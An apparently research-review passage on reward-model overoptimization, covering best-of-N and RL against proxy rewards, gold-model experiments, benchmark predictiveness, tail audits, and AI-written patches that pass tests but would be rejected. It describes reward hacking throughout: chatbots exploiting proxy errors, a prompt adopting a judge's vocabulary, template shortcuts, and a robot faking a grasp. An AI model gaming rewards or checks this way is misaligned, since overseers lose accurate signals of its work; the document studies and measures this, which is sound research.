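Using one pair from the stronger model instead of one from the weaker raised the rubrics' accuracy on high-quality answers from 42.2% to 45.8% and lowered it on low-quality answers from 67.9% to 66.7%. (Ties counted as wrong, so accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than chance.) A chatbot trained on medical questions with these rubrics won 26.5% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, up from 22.4%. This supports the theory well, because the chatbot's win rate rose even though the rubrics' accuracy improved only on high-quality answers.

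Refining the rubrics with four varied pairs of strong answers raised the win rate from 21.7% to 34.4%. In longer training runs, the win rate peaked early and fell quickly with unrefined rubrics, but fell much later with the varied pairs. Accuracy on high-quality answers doesn't fully explain the win rates, because it was slightly lower with the varied pairs (47.9%) than with four less varied ones (49.2%), which produced a lower win rate (31.4%). GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the win rates partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1. The score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, also rose from 0.300 with unrefined rubrics to 0.351 with the varied pairs.

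### What benchmark accuracy predicts

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with better and worse answers. If a reward model's errors were independent normal noise, developers would need only its accuracy on the benchmark. That accuracy would equal 1/2 + arcsin(√k)/π, where k is the shrinkage factor, which gives 75% for the running example (k = 0.5). Two reward models with the same accuracy would then do equally well at any N.

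Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that real reward models depart from this pattern. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the true gain from optimising it was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Proxies of similar accuracy could behave differently. With one model as the truth, true value hardly fell as N grew, whichever proxy was used, but with another it fell for nearly all of them.

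Wen and colleagues also varied the quality of the answers in the test pairs. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the pairs compared high-ranked answers with middling ones. For best-of-N selection, accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers was a better predictor. They attribute the difference to PPO optimising harder than best-of-N, which is consistent with the exponential weighting above.

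The choice of test answers can make a benchmark nearly useless for predicting overoptimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang et al., 2025) compared 16 benchmark designs for mathematics, using 14 reward models. It measured overoptimization as the area between a proxy's curve and a trusted model's curve as N grew to 1,024. This counts any gap between the curves, so a proxy can do badly on it without a reversal. Benchmark results explained only 3% of the variation in this measure when the correct answers were human-written and the wrong ones came from an unaligned version of GPT-4. The human solutions were much shorter than typical machine-written ones, so a reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones by style alone. When the benchmark used three correct and three wrong answers from a variety of models, its results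 explained 94% of the variation.

A design that explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimization explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, compared with 83% for another design. Each figure is based on at most 14 reward models, so the difference between 74% and 83% could easily be chance.

The strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), in which 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. The results correlated at 0.87 with benchmark scores. An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also found that reward models with higher scores brought larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. But at N = 16, only 15% of winners come from the top 1% of reward scores, so this kind of check hardly tests the extreme top. The 0.87 correlation also mostly reflects the difference between weak and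 strong models, because the 113 models vary widely in quality.

Among reward models that are all fairly good, accuracy predicts much less. Malik and colleagues trained chatbots by PPO with 17 reward models and got similar results from those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5. Some high-scoring reward models barely helped, mainly when the reward model and the chatbot had been trained from different starting models, even if both came from the same base model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with them.

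*R-Align* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the results of training. On one benchmark, all accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. A score that also checked the reasoning correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This suggests that some reward models choose the right answer for reasons that do not hold for new answers.

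*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores have a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N performance, compared with 0.09 for two earlier benchmarks. All of its rank correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if it ranked six reward models, and with so few models 0.26 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, grades best-of-16 winners by BERTScore, a measure of textual similarity, so its reference is itself a rough proxy. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), the reward model that was best at picking among 16 answers to questions about images scored worst on a recent reward benchmark.

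### Weak ranking within a question

A proxy can also fail at the top because it ranks answers to the same question poorly at every level of quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from 0 to 100. Across all answers, the scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would consider acceptable. Yet picking the highest-scored answer to each question captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

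The overall correlation of 0.47 came mostly from differences between questions. Some questions get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and GPT-5's scores often reflected this. These differences made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, but they don't help in choosing among answers to the same question. Within questions, the correlation was 0.27. Given the variance shares, agreement within questions contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation, so a judge that couldn't compare answers to the same question could still have reached 0.41.

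Ties made the selection worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, and a tie for first place leaves the choice to chance. In a separate test with two answers per question, having GPT-5 compare the answers directly raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many answers whose scores did not reflect the difference. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring.

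Landesberg also shows that a test set can easily hide this weakness. Adding one deliberately bad answer to each question raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four. Rescaling the scores to match the labels raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but barely changed the gain from selection, because the same answers still ranked highest.

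The low correlation within questions explains these results more directly than errors at the top would. With four answers, only 4% of winners come from the top 1% of scores, so the results are not evidence of errors there. The two faults also have different effects as N grows. With a weak ranking, extra draws improve results only slightly from the start. When errors concentrate at the top, selection improves results normally at small N and then makes them worse. If the ranking is backwards overall, even the second draw makes results worse.

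Most of the real failures that Gui and colleagues found involve poor ranking overall. In the six code-generation cases with a negative tail excess, the reward models ranked between 38.7% and 53.7% of pairs correctly, roughly as well as guessing. The four that fell below 50% did best at N = 1, and the other two at N = 2. The Tulu model, given only the answers to mathematics problems, ranked 58.1% of pairs correctly, and its calibration curve turned down at about the 75th percentile, far below the extreme top. This helps explain why ranking accuracy predicted failures in the public data almost as well as the tail excess did. Their clearest example of a proxy that ranks well overall but fails at the top is a simulated one, which ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Real examples could easily have gone undetected in the public data, though, because with 32 answers per question a defect in the top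 0.1% of scores would affect only 3% of selections.

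## What happens when a trusted model stands in for the truth?

Finding a defect in the top 0.1% of scores takes thousands of answers per question, far more than experts can label if each answer takes an hour. Researchers therefore replace the experts with a trusted model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the true values. They train a weaker reward model to predict the gold model's preferences, optimise against the weaker model, and check how the gold scores change.

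### How the experiment works

Gao and colleagues devised this design. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the project that produced InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons without new human labelling. They held back 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a chatbot against each proxy, using best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

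To make the scores comparable, they shifted each model's scores so that the original chatbot averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. They also rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's preferences on held-out pairs as closely as possible.

Because every answer has a gold score, one large pool gives the best-of-N result for every smaller N. For example, a pool of four answers contains six possible pairs. Best-of-2 selection picks the answer with the highest proxy score in three of them, the second-highest in two and the third-highest in one. Weighting these answers' gold scores by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 and adding them gives the average result over all pairs.

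### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original chatbot, and let R be the gain in average gold score. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted their results:

Best-of-N selection: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In the first formula, a is the initial rate of improvement and b determines how quickly that rate falls. The derivative, a − 2bd, is zero at the peak, d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues note that this curve probably fails for very light optimisation, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

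Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The best-of-N gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and an N of about 147, so an experiment that stopped at N = 100 would show no fall. The gain reaches 0.75 after about six draws (d = 1), but takes about 22,000 draws to fall back to 0.75 (d = 3), because d grows only with the square root of log N.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, since many curves that agree up to N = 1,000 would diverge beyond it. But they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, so their formula predicts when the gold score will peak but not how large the proxy's overstatement will be.

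### Gold score against proxy score

The easiest way to see errors at the top is to plot the selected answers' average gold score against their average proxy score, with one point for each level of optimisation. In the normal example, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.5. If errors concentrate at the top, the line bends because each equal increase in proxy score adds less gold score than the one before. A reversal appears as a downward slope. Rescaling the proxy only stretches the horizontal axis, so it cannot make a rising line fall.

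On this plot, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning look much more alike than when plotted against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but peaked at a higher gold score.

The gold score fell at high proxy scores. Independent normal errors cannot cause such a fall, and Gao and colleagues show that, when true values are normal, independent errors confined to a very narrow range cannot cause it either. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between a and the proxy's slope to ordinary noise. They attribute most of the b term to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

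The fall alone doesn't prove this second attribution, because independent heavy-tailed errors can also cause a fall. Only a gold score below zero, meaning that selected answers are worse than random ones, would rule out every kind of independent error as the cause. The best-of-N formula crosses zero at d = a/b, but with the coefficients above, reaching that point would take about 24 million draws.

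### Larger proxies, more data and larger chatbots

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the chatbot at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. The best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of the coefficient a fitted every proxy, and only b changed. With both methods, b was smaller for larger proxies, so gold scores held up better under heavy optimisation against them.

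More comparisons also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although less regularly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help. Proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs also seemed to withstand optimization equally well, whether the low loss came from size or data, but the evidence for this was weak.

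A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not change the gold score reached at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

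Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) later found a larger effect of chatbot size in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained chatbots to write stories and used a gold model with 32 billion parameters to rate them. Their proxies were language models that compared two stories and chose the better one. When the proxy wrote out its reasoning first, the gold rating of a chatbot with 8 billion parameters peaked at training step 130. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot peaked at around step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps. Larger chatbots may therefore exploit a proxy's weaknesses sooner. However, this experiment tracked training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence, so the two results do not directly conflict.

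### Two reward models from one data set

An earlier variant uses no gold model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained a chatbot to score highly on the first model and used the second only to check its outputs. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the second model's scores fell behind the first's, which indicates that the chatbot was exploiting errors specific to the first model. Larger reward models withstood optimisation better than smaller ones.

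Bai and colleagues warn that the two models may fail in the same way. Comparing their scores cannot reveal an error that both make on the same output. Suppose the true value has variance 1, these shared errors have variance 0.5, and each model's separate errors also have variance 0.5, all normal and independent. On average, an answer that scores 3 on the first model then scores 2.25 on the second and has a true value of 1.5. The first model overstates the value by 1.5, but the comparison shows a gap of only 0.75.

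Shared errors are likely because both halves of the data came from the same people. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken links. Both reward models could learn to reward such answers, and their scores would still agree. Halving the data has the opposite effect on the comparison, because it probably makes the errors the models don't share larger than they would be if each model were trained on all the data.

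Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers choose between snapshots of the chatbot from different stages of training. The reward model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of this discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single replies added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the chatbots. Even a comparison with human judgement can therefore exaggerate a proxy's errors among its highest-scored outputs if the humans and the proxy judge different inputs.

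Their remedy was to collect new comparisons on the optimised chatbot's answers and retrain the reward model on them. In a controlled test, crowdworkers preferred a chatbot whose reward model had learned partly from such data to one whose reward model had learned from the same number of ordinary comparisons. The curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, the gain is

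k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

so retraining adds b·d·log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Under these assumptions, retraining offsets part of the loss from the b term but does nothing about the ordinary noise reflected in a.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula and tests it with a much larger gold model.

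They assume that the true values of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of these answers is relevant to any given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so on average at most 2pM of them are relevant. The data carry no information about any other answer, so even a perfect user of the data can do no better than pick the best of these. Limiting the KL divergence to K also limits the gain, however good the data are. Together, the two limits give

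gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data limit the gain, and further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected true value in light of the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true value, so the theory explains why true value would level off but not why it would then fall.

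In the experiment, the gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained each kind of proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-N selection up to N = 8,192 on 128 new questions. The test alone needed about a million gold scores, which would take one expert more than 500 years of full-time work at an hour per label.

For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a line in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy barely distinguish the two formulas. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation.

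The formula fitted less well with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues drew preferences at random, so answers with similar gold scores were often ranked in the wrong order. This changed about a third of the labels. The formula then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, below the 97% to 99% that their abstract reports. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better.

Under the √(log M) formula, the benefit of more data diminishes quickly. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises the peak as much as going from 6,000 to about 86,000. But the formula describes only the height of the peak, so it doesn't distinguish a proxy whose gold score collapses after the peak from one whose gold score levels off.

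Aouad and colleagues also weighted answers exponentially by their proxy scores, which gives the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, and the fits were nearly identical. But they applied the weights to the same 8,192 answers per question. Actual retraining can make a chatbot write answers that the original would almost never produce, and this test could not detect errors in those answers.

### The method decides which errors it reaches

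*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible outputs, and two proxies score them with different errors.

| Output | Original probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
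| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is accurate on common outputs, and its average absolute error is only 0.05, but it badly overrates the two rarest outputs. Proxy B badly overrates the most common output, and labeling a few randomly chosen outputs would reveal this error.

Wahi compares three ways of optimising: best-of-N selection; the same exponential weighting by exp(λS), where a larger λ means stronger optimisation; and a simplified model of rewriting a prompt. The third can only shift probability by a limited amount along one fixed direction, towards output 5 or output 1. The table gives the average true value after optimisation, calculated from Wahi's formulas.

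| Method | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-N, N = 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-N, N = 4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Exponential weighting, λ = 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Limited shift | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, best-of-N selection does well at first but eventually returns output 5 almost every time. The limited shift still ends at 0.60 because it cannot move enough probability onto output 5. With proxy B, the same limit does not help, because the overrated output is already common and a small shift is enough to make it dominate.

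Even without heavy-tailed errors, staying close to the original model does not guarantee safety. In another of Wahi's examples, three equally likely outputs are all worthless, but the proxy gives one of them a score of 1. Moving probability away from that output lowers the overstatement from 0.33 to 0.15, at a KL divergence of 0.28. Moving a little probability towards it raises the overstatement to 0.40, at a divergence of 0.013.

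A proxy that passes a gold-model test under best-of-N selection may therefore still fail under reinforcement learning or prompt rewriting, so the test should use the same optimization method that developers plan to use. Wahi describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that a language-model judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

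### What a gold model misses

Labels from the gold model cost almost nothing, so researchers can trace the whole curve, including parts that would be too expensive for experts to label. They can also compare remedies, such as combining several reward models. But the results apply to real use only if a proxy differs from the gold model in much the same way as a real reward model differs from people's judgement.

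There is reason to doubt this when the two models are closely related. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both the gold model and the proxies, and they warn that correlation between reward models could make their setting unrepresentative. A proxy may match a related model more easily than it would match people, in which case the experiment understates the proxy's errors. The gold model also makes mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", at N = 10 and an answer about potholes at N = 30,000. The gold model gave the sponge answer 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55.

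Using a gold model from another family reduces this risk. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini as the proxy to grade its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they also graded its answers to a separate set of questions with the gold model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak.

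Yang and colleagues rely on the two curves moving in opposite directions rather than on the size of the gap, which could simply reflect a stricter gold judge. A fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a gold judge whose errors change with the chatbot's style could produce the same pattern, so they also examined which criteria the proxy wrongly marked as satisfied and how the answers changed. Both analyses pointed to template-like shortcuts.

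The results of Raychev and colleagues are harder to interpret for this reason. On a fixed set of stories, proxies that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold model more often than proxies that gave only a verdict. Yet the verdict-only proxies produced chatbots with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold model was itself a verdict-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have favoured stories that similar models rate highly. When a different and larger Qwen3 model judged a sample of the stories, those from the verdict-only runs won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one of these runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated snapshot opened with the same line. The gold model compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across the collection.

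Simulations don't need a gold model, which may be unreliable, because their designers define the true reward exactly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-sugar control and a video game. More capable agents earned a lower true reward under five of them, and in four of those five the true reward dropped suddenly at some level of capability. In one traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded a high average speed when the real goal was short journeys. Small models let their car merge onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck. A smooth curve fitted to the smaller models would not have predicted this change, so the regular curves that Gao and colleagues found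 may not extend to much more capable systems. Gao and colleagues give a similar warning, because their chatbots were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

Gao and colleagues name a different omission as the main limitation of their work. Their design measures how far a proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels may depart from what people want. In an earlier experiment they cite, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it was grasping a ball, and the human judges approved. A gold model trained on such judgements would give the fake grasp a high score, and the grasp would count as a success in the experiment.

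## How can a few true labels test the top-scored outputs?

Labels from experts or exact checks avoid the doubts about gold models, but they cost too much to trace a whole curve. An audit therefore has to use them on the top-scored outputs, where selection makes its picks. Gui and colleagues propose such an audit for best-of-N selection. It estimates the calibration curve Q(u) near the top of the ranking and limits N if the top-scored answers turn out worse than average.

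### The audit step by step

The auditor samples questions, draws a pool of answers to each, and ranks the answers by score within each question. A single ranking of all the answers would mostly reflect how easy the questions are, and that doesn't affect which answer to a question is selected. The auditor gives each answer in a tie the average true value of the tied answers, because best-of-N selection chooses among them at random.

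Experts then label some answers from the top band of each ranking and some lower-ranked answers to the same questions. Without that comparison, a 40% error rate among the top-scored answers might only mean that the questions are hard. Experts should see the answers in random order and without scores, since a high score could influence their judgement. A sensible top band covers about 1/N of the answers, for the largest N the developers plan to use. At N = 64, a band covering the top 10% would mix the likely winners with many answers that rarely win.

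The labels then give an estimate of V(N), the expected true value of the winner. If all K answers in a pool have labels, the auditor can weight them as Gao and colleagues weighted their gold scores. The weight of the answer ranked j-th from the bottom is its chance of being the best of N random draws from the pool,

C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The other N − 1 draws must all come from the j − 1 answers below it. If experts label only a few random answers in each band, the auditor can use the chance that the winner's quantile lies between a and b, which is b^N − a^N, and multiply it by the average true value in that band.

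Finally, the auditor chooses a limit on N using half of the questions and tests it on the other half. The optimizer's curse applies to this choice too, so the estimate for the best-looking N is probably too high. The auditor has to split the data by question because answers to the same question resemble each other, and if they were divided between the halves, the same chance errors would affect both.

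Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never has more turning points than Q(u). So if Q(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, the auditor can stop at the first N where another draw no longer helps, because no larger N does better. But an average over questions may have several peaks, for instance if easy questions peak early and hard ones late, and an auditor who follows this rule can then stop too soon.

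### A worked example

Suppose developers plan to show users the highest-scored of 64 answers. They draw 100 answers to each of 100 questions. For each question, experts mark one random answer from each of three score bands as right or wrong. This takes 300 labels instead of the 10,000 needed to mark every answer.

| Band | Right, first 50 questions | Right, other 50 questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
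| Bottom 80% | 21 | 19 | 40% |
| Next 18% | 36 | 34 | 70% |
| Top 2% | 13 | 17 | 30% |

The average over all answers, with each band weighted by its size, is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.18 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.45. The tail excess of the top 2% is 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, with a standard error of about 0.06. The drop from the middle band to the top one is 0.40, about six standard errors. Labelling 300 answers at random would have shown almost none of this, because only about six would have come from the top 2%.

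On the first 50 questions, the estimated accuracy is 0.47 at N = 1, 0.60 at N = 8, 0.58 at N = 16 and 0.39 at N = 64. If the developers consider only powers of two, they choose a limit of 8, which seems to gain 21 percentage points over N = 64. On the other 50 questions, the gain is 15 points, with a standard error of about 5. Only the second estimate is free of selection bias, because the developers didn't use those questions to choose the limit.

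In their audit, Gui and colleagues consider a limit only when the tail excess is negative, which can miss a reversal. If the top band had been right 60% of the time, its tail excess would have been +0.14, but accuracy would still have peaked at about 0.66 near N = 17 and fallen to 0.63 at N = 64. Comparing the top band with the one just below it would catch this case.

### Mathematics answers without their questions

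Gui and colleagues first tried the audit on mathematics, where a program could check every final answer. They tested 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and input format, using one set of competition problems and one of grade-school word problems. Accuracy clearly fell in only one combination, in which the Tulu reward model was given answers to the competition problems without the questions. The loss was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 8.8.

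The natural explanation is that a reward model can't score an answer reliably without the question. To test this, the same answers were rescored in two other ways, once with a fixed placeholder replacing every question and once with each answer paired with the wrong question.

| What Tulu saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Loss by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.5 points |
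| Answer only | 58.1% | −0.031 | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +0.023 | 16 | 1.0 point |

The loss was distinguishable from zero only in the answer-only format. Tulu had no more information about the question with a placeholder than with the answer alone, yet its top-scored answers were nearly as good with the placeholder as with the real question. The answer-only format also presented the answer as the user's message, while the other formats kept it in the chatbot's reply. That change of role may explain much of the failure, although the experiment can't isolate its effect completely.

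A second reward model, from the Skywork series, did not have this problem. Its tail excess was +0.101 with answers alone and +0.084 with questions and answers, but fell to +0.005 with wrong questions.

Tulu's top-scored answers in the answer-only format were shorter than the others and contained fewer equations, so rewarding length does not explain its failure either. These answers were also less likely to mark a final answer clearly, whereas the top-scored answers were more likely to do so when the question was included.

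### The public data

The larger test used a public collection of four chatbots' answers to about 500 questions on each of five tasks, with 32 responses per question: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on each task, comparing the four highest-scored responses to each question with all 32. The table lists the six negative tails, all in Python programming.

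| Reward model | Tail excess, top eighth | Best N | Loss by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 points |

The incorrect programs near the top looked polished. They were typically about 13% longer than other incorrect responses and slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to document it. They were less likely to include examples or checks. All six reward models scored the same responses, so their results are closer to one observation than six. The results also don't show that polish caused the high scores.

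The sign of the tail excess also depended on which chatbot wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on those by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models also had a positive tail excess for some chatbots and a negative one for others. An audit of one chatbot's answers is therefore weak evidence about another's, and developers who replace the chatbot need to repeat the audit.

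Gui and colleagues included a deliberately bad scorer that favoured long responses, and the audit found a negative tail for it on all five tasks. This check matters because the audit mostly found no negative tail for the other scorers, and a method unable to detect one would have given the same result. The width of the top band made little difference. Narrowing it from the top four responses to the top two made one science case also negative, and widening it to the top eight moved Eurus just above zero.

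These experiments used answers that all had labels already, so they show that the tail statistic works when labels are plentiful, but not how often an auditor with a few hundred labels would reach the same conclusion.

### Tail excess against ranking accuracy

For each of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the questions were split in half, and a limit chosen on each half was tested on the other. In nine of the resulting 130 tests, the chosen limit clearly improved accuracy. A useful warning sign should rank these nine above the rest. The standard measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test from the nine ranks above a randomly chosen test from the other 121.

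Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983, and plain ranking accuracy had 0.972. The difference of 0.012 has a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data do not show that tail excess predicts better. With only nine positive cases, the data were unlikely to show a difference even if one existed. A third statistic, which used the spread of the top scores without any labels, had an AUC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing.

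This comparison favors measuring ranking accuracy first for developers who only want to know whether a reward model is risky. Random pairs of answers are easy to collect, and their labels have other uses. The tail statistic has two advantages that the comparison doesn't measure. It indicates which values of N are dangerous, since a fault in the top 1% matters mainly once N is about 100. It can also detect a fault in a proxy that ranks well overall, such as the simulated one that ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Stretching or squeezing the score scale changes neither measure, though Gui and colleagues list this as an advantage of the tail statistic.

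### What a limit on N gains

Limiting N when the first half of the questions showed a negative tail raised accuracy over always using N = 32 by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations (95% interval: 0.2 to 1.7). Nearly all of this gain came from the six combinations with negative tails, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points. The gain remained significant for four of those six after a correction for testing many combinations.

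Gui and colleagues also tried keeping all 32 answers and picking one at random, with higher-ranked answers more likely to be chosen. This gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six bad combinations, nearly the same as limiting the number of answers. A limit also saves computing time because it requires fewer answers.

For the four reward models that did best at N = 1, however, limiting N to its best value means showing the user a random answer, so the remedy is to stop using the reward model for that task. A limit is useful only for the other two, which did better at some larger N.

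An audit that finds no problem also covers only the values of N it measured. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to some N, another curve exists that is almost identical over that range but later falls to the average. The audit therefore doesn't establish that the 59 combinations without a negative tail are safe at N = 1,000.

### People relabelling optimised outputs

People have to judge whether a summary is good, because no program can check it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarising models against a reward model to increasing degrees, then had people compare each model's summaries with reference summaries. The reward model predicted steady improvement. People preferred the lightly optimised summaries to the original model's, but their approval fell with further optimisation, and eventually the reward model's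 predictions were negatively correlated with their judgements. The study could show this reversal because people judged summaries at several degrees of optimisation. Judging only the most optimised summaries would have shown only that the scores were too high.

### Code that passes its tests

Software developers often use automated tests as a proxy for whether a code change is good. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, counts a proposed change, or patch, as successful if it passes a set of tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked this proxy against expert judgement in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each one.

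METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a good part of any rejection rate reflects strictness or chance. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Test pass rates were on average 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates, and 35 points higher than the unadjusted ones.

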